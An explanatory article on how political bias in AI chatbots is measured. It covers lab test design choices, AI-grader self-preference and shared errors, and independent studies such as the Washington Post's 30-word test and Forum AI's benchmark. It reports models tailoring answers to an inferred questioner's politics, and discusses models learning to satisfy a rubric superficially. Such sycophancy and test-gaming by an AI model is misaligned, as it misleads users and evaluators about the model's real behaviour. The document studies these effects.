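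Drugs stay the same for decades, so independent researchers have time to gather evidence about them. AI labs replace their models much sooner. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 less than three months later. If an outside team needs a year for a careful study, the lab will usually have replaced the model by the time the study is finished, and it can reply that the new one is better.

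## Which choices in a bias test can favour the company that makes it?

A lab can report every number accurately and still get a flattering result, because the score depends on how it designed the test. The lab decides what counts as bias, which topics and wordings to use, how to set up the models, how strict to be, which model grades the answers, and how to average and publish the scores. Most of these decisions have several reasonable options, and staff who know their own model can often guess which ones will favour it. When The Washington Post replicated a bias test, changes to the design reversed a result.

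### Definitions and topics

Anthropic's test has three measures, and a different company leads on each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for even-handedness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, and xAI's Grok 4 refused the fewest requests. Each company could therefore have published an accurate chart with its own model on top. Anthropic made even-handedness its main measure even though its models came third and fourth on it, which is some evidence that it did not choose the measure to favour its own models.

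Another definition could change the order again. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge an answer's neutrality by how much people on each side of an issue approve of it. Ideally, both sides approve equally, and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbots' answers, and a short answer with one paragraph for each side met this standard most often. A chatbot that refused every political question would treat both sides alike, but it would probably do badly by this definition because neither side would get any help.

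OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased than the older GPT-4o. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* says that on a quiz that makes models agree or disagree with short statements, the newer GPT 5.6 was the furthest left and GPT-4o was among the most moderate. Both results can be true, since a model can lean left on a quiz and still answer users' questions fairly. But a company that wanted to show progress would have a reason to prefer OpenAI's kind of test.

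Outside researchers can also end up using a definition that comes from one of the competitors. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares xAI's online encyclopedia with Wikipedia. Its definition of neutrality is based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy because Grokipedia had not published one. This may favour Wikipedia, whose editors are supposed to follow that policy. The researchers repeated part of the test without the definition, and labs could run the same check on their own tests.

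The choice of topics matters because a model's lean varies by issue. Stray and colleagues found that liberals approved of most models' ordinary answers more than conservatives did. But on a few issues most of the models leaned the other way, and Grok's lean changed from issue to issue. A tester could make a model like Grok look more liberal, or more balanced, by changing the list of issues.

OpenAI limited its own choice of topics by taking some from the main parties' platforms, though it does not explain how it chose the cultural ones. Both labs also treat American politics as two-sided. Such a test could miss unfair treatment of a libertarian who agrees with conservatives about guns and with liberals about abortion.

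### Wording

OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones, so their average score depends on the mix of questions. For example, a model that scored 0.02 on neutral and mildly slanted questions and 0.20 on charged ones would average 0.092 on OpenAI's test, where two of the five questions on each topic are charged. If only one in five were charged, the same model would average 0.056. That drop of almost 40%, with no change in the model, is larger than the 30% improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

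OpenAI deserves some credit for including so many hard questions. Stray and colleagues also found that people approved less of answers to charged prompts. Their prompts were lightly edited Reddit posts, so they had less control over the wording than a lab that writes its own.

Anthropic's test uses one short prompt at a time, as the company acknowledges, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced and takes sides as the conversation goes on. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through role-played dilemmas in four stages, with growing pressure to choose a side. AI graders rated how firmly the models committed to a position on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 during the role-play, but the models' overall political lean hardly changed between the first stage and the last.

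### Settings

In Anthropic's comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama had system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic had recently updated Claude's system prompt to encourage the political behaviour the company wants, such as using neutral terms and making the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic therefore tested Claude with instructions that closely matched what the test measured.

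Anthropic's rule of using system prompts wherever they were public is reasonable, but it meant comparing Claude as people use it in Anthropic's app with a version of GPT-5 that ordinary ChatGPT users do not see. The reasoning settings probably mattered less, at least for Claude, because Anthropic tested its models with and without extended thinking and found no significant improvement with it on.

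A later experiment suggests how much test conditions can affect a model's score. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's 1,350 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model than Llama 4 Maverick, with an instruction to be unbiased. It scored 82%, compared with 66% for Llama 4 Maverick in Anthropic's comparison. The instruction may explain part of the gap, but the two tests also used different Claude models as graders. A weaker model may also look even-handed more easily, because it can give both sides equally thin answers.

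### Training on the traits that the test measures

Anthropic rewards Claude during training for discussing different perspectives without taking sides, then measures how often Claude acknowledges opposing perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 12 points higher on that measure than the nearest model from another company. The result reflects how Claude behaves, but other companies may never have tried to teach this habit, and some may think a persuasive essay should only persuade.

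When a lab trains a model on the traits its own test measures, the model has an advantage over rivals whose makers had other aims. The score also becomes a poorer guide to behaviour the test does not cover. A model might learn to add "however" and "although" to its essays, which the rubric counts as acknowledging the other side, while still choosing weaker evidence for one party.

Harris and colleagues show that training a model on material similar to a bias test can change its score substantially, even without using the test's own prompts. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts using the categories and task types from Anthropic's test, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on deliberately slanted answers to them. The model's even-handedness score fell from 82% to about 50%. In another version, each training prompt stated the slant of its answer, and the researchers asked for unbiased answers during the test.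 That model scored 65%.

The researchers warn that one Claude model wrote the training answers and a related one graded the results, so part of the 15-point difference may come from the grader scoring familiar writing higher. A lab that used its own model for both jobs would have the same problem. It would still be right to correct a bias its test revealed, but would then need a different test to find out whether the correction worked beyond the original test.

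### The rubric and the pass mark

Anthropic says it chose a "happy medium between comprehensiveness and achievability" in deciding how many qualities the grader should compare. With enough requirements, hardly any pair of answers would count as even-handed. A score of 95% therefore depends partly on how hard Anthropic decided to make the test. This has little effect on comparisons between models, which all face the same standard, but it matters to a reader who takes 95% to mean that Claude is fair 95% of the time.

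The grader's cut-off also affects the score. Anthropic normally counts an answer as acknowledging opposing perspectives if the grader gives that verdict a probability above 0.5. When Anthropic compared Claude's grading with GPT-5's, it lowered Claude's cut-off on this measure to 0.1, because that matched GPT-5's verdicts best. GPT-5 was apparently much more likely than Claude to grade an answer as acknowledging opposing perspectives. The published figures of 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5 use the 0.5 cut-off, and would have been higher with a cut-off of 0.1.

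OpenAI's rubric measures how closely an answer fits OpenAI's own idea of objectivity. This is a sensible way to find out whether ChatGPT behaves as intended, but if OpenAI ran the test on Claude, it would be judging Claude by a standard it wrote for its own models.

### Averages and denominators

Anthropic gives each of its 150 topics the same weight, so the nine pairs on one topic count for two-thirds of a percentage point of a model's score. A model could fail every pair on six topics, pass all the others, and still score 96%, as Grok did. If those six topics made up 30% of people's political conversations, a score weighted by use would be 70%. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public.

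OpenAI's estimate for real ChatGPT traffic, under 0.01%, means fewer than one biased response in 10,000. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the 10,000 were political:

| Political share of all responses | Political responses in 10,000 | Highest share of them that could be biased |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% (the US share Anthropic found on Claude) | 575 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% |

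The last column gives upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. The limit would be higher for emotionally charged questions alone, because there are fewer of them and OpenAI found more bias there.

OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of political responses in its sample, and the total sample size would also help. Even if OpenAI had found no biased responses, it would have needed about 30,000 responses to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. If 1% of those were political, the estimate would be based on about 300 political responses.

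### Publication

A lab also chooses how to describe a result. OpenAI said the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It could have said just as accurately that their bias scores fell by 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which sounds much less impressive.

A lab that can make these choices after seeing some results has many versions of the test to pick from. Three measures, two system-prompt settings, three graders and two ways of weighting topics give 36 versions. The lab could defend nearly any of them, and readers would see only the one it published. Running the same version again could also change the result. Anthropic warns that scores may vary between runs by somewhat more than its confidence intervals indicate.

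Regular reporting limits this freedom. Anthropic reports on political bias with each new model and gave the subject its own section in a June 2026 system card, so readers would now notice a missing result. Publishing the test materials also helps. Stray and colleagues describe the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. That is fair to OpenAI's test but too harsh on Anthropic's, because anyone can download Anthropic's prompts and try many of the 36 versions.

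### How to tell self-preference from quality

A grader may score its own model's answers too generously, but a high score is not enough to prove it, because the answers may simply be good. A simple formula separates the possible causes:

score = quality + grader severity + self-preference

Quality is the score an ideal grader would give under the rubric. Severity is how harsh or lenient a grader is with every model, and it is negative for a harsh grader. Self-preference is the extra credit a grader gives to its own model.

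Suppose companies A and B each use their own model to grade both models' answers. The numbers here are invented:

| Grader | Model A's score | Model B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| Model B | 85 | 83 | 2 |

Model B grades more harshly, but this lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect A's lead. That lead equals the true difference in quality plus A's self-preference when A grades, and the true difference minus B's self-preference when B grades. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives the sum of the two self-preferences, which is 4 points.

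The table cannot show how much of those 4 points comes from each grader's self-preference. Model A is really 2 points better if they all come from grader A, and 6 points better if they all come from grader B. An independent measure, such as ratings by people, would show how to divide them. If people put model A ahead by 3 points, grader A's self-preference is 3 points and grader B's is 1.

### How large self-preference is

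*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed version of this formula. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the models and trained people rated the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and they also favoured other models from the same company. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The self-preference was small but comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could change which of the two ranked higher.

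In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two labs' political graders. They first used programming tasks, where a computer can check whether an answer meets each requirement. When an answer failed a requirement, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as met for its own answers as for unrelated models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely.

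GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so the large ratio compares two small error rates. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to grade, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

The same researchers then used medical conversations, where many of the criteria are matters of judgement, as they are in politics. A majority vote of five AI models served as the anchor. The table shows how many points out of 100 each grader added to or took from the anchor's scores, after adjusting for its general severity:

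| Grader | GPT-5's answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers | Extra lead for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.63 | +2.01 | 2.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.87 | +1.52 | 0.35 |

The same subtraction as before gives a combined self-preference of 2.27 points. The anchor lets us split this figure between the two models, and all of it comes from GPT-5, since Claude's scores were slightly more generous to GPT-5 than to Claude itself. The anchor is not fully independent, because its five voters included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller OpenAI model. The researchers think this makes their estimates of self-preference too low.

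GPT-5 thinking graded both GPT-5 and the older models in OpenAI's political test. GPT-5's improvement over the older models was equivalent to about three or four points out of 100, so a grading bias of a few points could matter. Nobody has measured GPT-5 thinking's self-preference on political answers, however. It may also have favoured GPT-4o and o3 because they come from the same company, which would reduce GPT-5's advantage over them.

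Hiding the models' names does little to stop a model from favouring its own answers when it grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when models ranked answers to medical questions, each ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did. Hiding who wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the effect. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, ranked them higher than the other graders did.

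Models may favour answers from their own family partly because the text is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four developers compare answers, with no model judging its own. Support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it than when the judge came from another family. Models could also predict the text of related models more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers do not claim that this reduction proves the cause.

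Awuni and colleagues also show that a simple comparison can easily mislead. When they compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi hardly biased. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest, so the comparison reflected quality as well as favouritism. After correcting for quality, they found almost the same bias in both graders, at 7.6 points.

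Some researchers find less self-preference once they account for other reasons a model might choose its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to judge. A fair test compares how often it does this with how often it chooses an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten models rated their own choices above others' choices, but there was no significant self-preference after adjusting for quality, though individual models varied widely. A lab therefore cannot tell whether its grader is biased without testing that model on that task.

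Anthropic's method gives some protection against self-preference. Its grader compares two answers from the same model, so a Claude grader that favours Claude's style should favour both. Self-preference could still affect the result if the writer and the grader share a weakness. For example, if Claude leaves out the best argument for one side because it gives that argument too little weight, a Claude grader may miss the omission. OpenAI's grader scores one answer at a time, so a preference for its own style would affect the score directly.

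When comparing two answers, some graders favour one because of its position. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55% of the verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Stronger graders are less affected, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Anthropic's technical notes do not mention swapping the order. An order effect would mostly make equally good answers look unequal, so it would probably have lowered Claude's score as well as the other models' scores.

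### What Anthropic's checks on its grader can show

Chance could explain much of the 92% agreement between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness. Suppose each grader passes 90% of pairs, which is close to the average score in Anthropic's comparison. Two graders giving random verdicts at that rate would both pass 81% of pairs and both fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 points the graders achieved:

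kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

That is almost exactly the 0.55 Anthropic reports. Under the same assumption, each grader would fail 10 pairs in every 100, but GPT-5 would pass four of the ten that Claude failed. The graders therefore agree much less on failures, which determine whether a model scores 94% or 97%.

Anthropic recommends comparing the models' 92% agreement with the 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise, and concludes that the models were substantially more consistent. This does not follow unless the people passed a similar share of pairs. If they passed only 75%, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60, slightly higher than the two models' kappa. High agreement also does not show that the grades are accurate, because two graders can agree and both be wrong.

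Anthropic's description implies that the correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' scores is based on the six models in the comparison. If so, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect.

A correlation of 0.86 can even hide a complete reversal among the leading models, because Llama's score was so much lower than the rest. The first row of this table gives the published scores, and the second gives scores from an invented grader:

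| Grader | Gemini | Grok | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 89 | 66 |
| Invented grader | 89 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 75 |

The invented grader reverses the order of the top five models, yet the correlation is still 0.86. Anthropic's appendix includes a chart of the scores GPT-5 actually gave, which is more useful than the correlation for checking the ranking.

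Self-preference cannot directly explain why Claude and GPT-5 graded Llama 4 differently, because neither grader is a Meta model. GPT-5 may have been more lenient in general, and Llama's score had the most room to rise. But Anthropic attributes the gap to the graders interpreting the rubric differently, with Claude stricter about differences in substance and quality.

Claude's reading is closer to Anthropic's published description of even-handedness, under which responses should have similar depth and evidence. A lab should still be cautious about concluding that its own grader's reading is better. Here, Claude's reading lowered a competitor's score, and Anthropic both benefited from that and investigated the disagreement.

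### Biases that all the graders share

A rival's grader can expose self-preference, but not a bias that both graders share. If both overrate the same kind of answer, they give it the same extra points, which look like a sign of quality. Many language models are trained on similar text and in similar ways, so shared mistakes are likely.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 make the same mistakes as judges. Each model picked the better of two answers in several hundred cases where the researchers already had a trusted verdict. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

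The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three models together are worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on political answers were as correlated as theirs, Anthropic's two graders would be worth about 1.3 independent ones. GPT-5 would still add something, but much less than a reader might expect from a competitor's model.

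Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent votes, and that the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this can inflate scores. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so models that share the grader's weaknesses score too high.

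Those studies used questions with trusted answers, which tests of political bias lack, so a shared slant is harder to detect. Khetan and Khetan chose Grok, GPT and Claude models as graders because their political leanings seemed to differ, yet the three agreed closely, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91. The researchers also had them grade a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The three graders gave the balanced answer very similar scores, averaging 15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

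All the graders may place the political centre too far to the left. The supposedly balanced answer may also have leaned left, since the researchers had no independent check on it. Agreement among the graders cannot settle this, because if they share a leftward slant, graders from all three companies would rate a slightly left-leaning model as neutral.

Human ratings can help expose a shared bias, and some academic tests of political bias already include them. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat countries in international conflicts, used a second AI grader, hid the countries' names in some answers, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the AI's scores. Hiding the names made little difference, and the two people agreed reasonably well with the main grader.

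*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the scores of three AI graders with people's ratings of how far 100 answers leaned left or right. The AI graders' average scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings. The graders captured the general direction but could be well off on a single answer. The test was hard because the researchers took the answers from the condition in which the AI graders had agreed least.

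A lab would need people to rate only some of the answers. *LLM judges on trial*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a statistical method that estimates the models' scores and the graders' biases together. Outsiders could use a method like this, with human ratings for a few hundred of Anthropic's published pairs, to estimate how much of each score came from the grader. They would have to choose the raters carefully, since people also have political biases. In the sycophancy study, for example, three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory rated the 100 answers, and they might well share a political outlook.

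## What do independent tests find, and are they more reliable?

Independent tests usually find that chatbots lean left by American standards, while the labs report little bias. The independent results are more credible in one respect, because outsiders have less reason than a lab to want a model to do well. But these results depend heavily on how testers ask their questions, and outsiders who test the same model can disagree about which way it leans.

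### How Americans rate chatbots' answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked them to judge the slant. They collected 180,126 judgments, or about 18 per person (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

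*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a milder left-wing slant in the models of seven of the companies. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

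The agreement between the parties is the study's main strength. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the result might have reflected their distrust of technology companies. The ratings still measure readers' perceptions, and Hall acknowledges that people may find a correct answer slanted or a wrong one neutral. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing topics that mainly concern values.

They also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem better and less slanted. The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Some of the improvement may therefore come from a cautious tone, which a company could teach a model without changing which arguments it presents.

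### How Grok can lean left and still score 96%

When Hall's team repeated the survey with the main models available in late summer 2025, people rated Grok as the most left-leaning. Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left-wing slant. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, ahead of both Claude models.

Both results can be right because the researchers asked for different things. Suppose someone asks Grok whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and it argues for abolition. Most readers would call that answer left-leaning. Now suppose two other people ask for persuasive essays, one for abolition and one against, and Grok writes both equally well. Anthropic's grader would pass that pair, but it wouldn't measure which side Grok takes when the user leaves the choice open.

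The settings and graders differed too, and the two teams may have tested different versions of Grok. Hall's result is more relevant to someone who uses a chatbot to think through an issue, and Anthropic's to a speechwriter with clients in both parties.

### Hall's case against self-grading

Hall objects to both labs' tests because each lab used its own models to judge bias. *AI's Political Architecture* gives three reasons. First, a model's bias may come from its training data, instructions and company policies, and a grader shaped by the same influences may not notice it, much as partisan people rarely think they are biased. Second, models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of real Americans. Third, the public may not trust a company that grades its own models, even if its ratings are accurate.

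The argument about shared background is sound, but it also counts against using a rival's model, since leading models share many mistakes. Hall's research directly found the mismatch with human ratings, though how much it matters depends on the purpose of the test. A grader that cannot predict readers' reactions is poor at measuring perceived slant. It might still be able to tell whether two essays are equally well argued, which is closer to what Anthropic asks of it. Someone who reads only one of the essays could not judge that.

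*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, compares a lab that tests itself with a company that audits its own accounts. The comparison supports outside testing but also shows its limits, since outside auditors tend to favour whoever hired them.

### The Washington Post's 30-word test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the questions from Westwood's study to six newer models. Schaul, who wrote up the test in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), explains that the models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter then marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for all six:

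| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave just one answer with only right-leaning arguments. Grok gave such answers more often than any other model, but it gave answers with only left-leaning arguments even more often.

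With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok differed by one answer. If the questions are a sample of all the political questions people might ask, Claude's 43% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The Post repeated each question five times and got fairly stable results. That shows the models were consistent, but it does not make the 30 questions more representative.

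The scoring is easy to understand and check, but crude. A model that listed arguments from both sides and then always recommended the left's policy would count as balanced. Gemini got credit for giving both sides on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. It was the only model to offer an argument in favour, though many people would not count that as an advantage.

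Arya's result is another reason for caution. Gab says it built the chatbot on "conservative principles", and Arya rated Republicans far above Democrats in Brookings' test, yet half its answers in the Post's test were entirely left-leaning. The Post may have exposed a weakness in Gab's attempt to make the model conservative, or the short answers and the choice of questions may have made even a right-wing chatbot's answers lean left.

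OpenAI told the Post that it could not reproduce the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said it tests for bias before every launch, that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more room to add context.

### What happened when a critic changed the instructions

A critic of the Post's article reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing one feature at a time. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

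| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun reproduced the Post's result for GPT-5.5 under the Post's conditions, so OpenAI may have failed to reproduce that result because it used different settings.

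Removing the instructions lowered GPT-5.5's figure by 46 points on the same questions. A model limited to 30 words may pick a side because it has no room for the other one, but the word limit explains less than half of the drop. The critic suspected another instruction, which told the models not to give "the essay" a title. People often write essays to argue for one position, so the word "essay" may have encouraged one-sided answers. Further runs supported this, but the differences were within the margin of error.

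The last step is more debatable because it changed which questions were included. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquering territory, where a model's "no" matches the view of most conservatives as well as most liberals.

The reported figures imply that the critic's rule removed 11 of the 30 questions. With no instructions, GPT-5.5 gave 51 entirely left-leaning answers out of 150 (34%), and 36 of them were to the removed questions. Its answers were therefore one-sided 65% of the time on the removed questions and 16% on the rest. All of Claude's one-sided answers were also to the removed questions. Another critic could have set the threshold at 20% or 40% and reported a different number. The 34% is fairer to compare with the Post's 80%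 because both cover the same questions.

The critic also replaced the reporter with two AI graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the two companies whose models were being tested. This probably had little effect on the figures in the table, because GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched 178 of the Post's 180 original labels, and it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer mentions both sides.

The graders also used a stricter measure, which also counted answers that covered both sides but favoured the left. On the 19 remaining questions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29% of Claude's. Self-preference could matter more here, since judging a slight lean leaves more room for error. The result still suggests that giving a model more space removes most of the one-sided answers without removing the lean.

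The critic was not neutral either. They complained that the Post's article supported a false story President Trump tells about AI labs, and warned that he could use it to make the labs favour him. But the critic published the code and data, so readers who distrust the motive can check the work.

### Models adapt to whoever they think is asking

Even a carefully worded quiz may partly measure a model's guess about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models a popular online quiz called the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. Pew recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered its questions, so the researchers could see which party each model's answers resembled more.

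On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the six models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%, and all six models were closer to Republicans on most questions. When the person instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the models were closer to Democrats 85% to 93% of the time.

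The models moved much further to the right than to the left, partly because they were already close to the Democratic answers and had less room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models may also have already been tailoring their answers to a liberal academic. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked who was probably asking, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies.

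A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat these replies with caution. In another condition, the person said they were a university researcher, and the results barely changed. The models may have already assumed the person was a researcher, or the statement may have had no effect on their answers.

If the explanation is right, survey-style tests exaggerate the left-wing lean that users would see after revealing that they are conservative. The lean is still real for users who reveal nothing about themselves. The labs' partisan prompts partly avoid this problem because they reveal the user's politics.

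The study also shows that one kind of score is a poor predictor of another. Llama 4 Maverick had the least left-leaning Political Compass score of the six models but by far the lowest score in Anthropic's comparison.

### A calmer picture from Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used longer and more realistic tasks, such as essays, blog posts and social media posts, before Sweden's September 2026 election. The research team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, gave six models 77 writing tasks in Swedish on each of 107 issues. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports just over 148,000 texts, which works out to three for every combination of model, task and issue.

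The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal, such as nationalising schools, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. OpenAI's model stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, although GPT-5.5 had been the most one-sided model in the Post's test. Grok was very different from the others on migration, crime and gender.

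These results are more consistent with the American ones than they seem. The Swedish political center may well be to the left of the American one, for example on public healthcare. The Swedish team also used a different OpenAI model and asked for longer texts. Still, the study shows that "chatbots lean left" is too simple as a general claim, because a model's lean depends on which country's politics the tester measures it against.

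### Neutrality as defined by experts

Forum AI instead asked experts to define neutrality. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which Hall co-wrote, describes how the company interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they judge political information. The company turned the interviews into written standards, had other experts apply them to sample answers, and adjusted AI graders until they reproduced the experts' verdicts.

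The standards depend on what the user asked. If someone requests an argument for one side, neutrality means supplying it rather than refusing. A question about what the government should do calls for a balanced answer. If a question contains a false or insulting premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.

In May 2026 Forum AI gave four models 3,135 prompts, with web search available:

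| Model | Answers judged neutral | Direction of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | Left 4.9 times as often as right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | Left 12.7 times as often as right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | Left 15.5 times as often as right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | Right 4.2 times as often as left |

The ratios look dramatic because they count only failed answers. Claude failed on 17.8% of the prompts, so at most about 16.5% of all its answers leaned left. By the same calculation, at most 24% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left and at most 24% of Grok's leaned right.

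One pair of prompts helps explain why this test and Anthropic's can give different results. Forum AI told the models in one prompt that voter ID laws protect democracy and in the other that they threaten it. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that ChatGPT agreed with each prompt, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. Anthropic's grader might have passed ChatGPT's two answers because each user got similar help, but Forum AI failed both.

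Expert standards have their own weaknesses. When two experts applied them independently, their agreement on neutrality was 0.72, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Their agreement on the direction of the lean was 0.65, just under Forum AI's minimum of 0.67. Forum AI's neutrality grader matched the experts' verdicts about 86% of the time, so the 0.8-point gap between Gemini and Claude means very little. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of qualified experts might have produced different standards.

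Forum AI still relies on the labs' models as graders. Claude Opus 4.6 graded neutrality, and GPT-5.4 graded the direction of the lean. The experts' labels provide an outside check on these graders that Anthropic's test lacks, but a Claude model still judged Claude against its rivals. Forum AI keeps its decision flowcharts and test prompts private, so outsiders cannot examine the full method or rerun the test. It withholds the prompts so that labs cannot train on them.

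### Asking chatbots how to vote

The most extreme results come from a forced-choice study by Convovo, an AI research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The studio asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok Picked Republicans 92% of Time, OpenAI's GPT Picked Democrats 97%* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

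A forced choice makes a small preference look large. A model that slightly preferred the Democrat in every race would choose Democrats 100% of the time, just like a model with a strong preference. The 97% therefore shows that GPT's preference was consistent, but not how strong it was.

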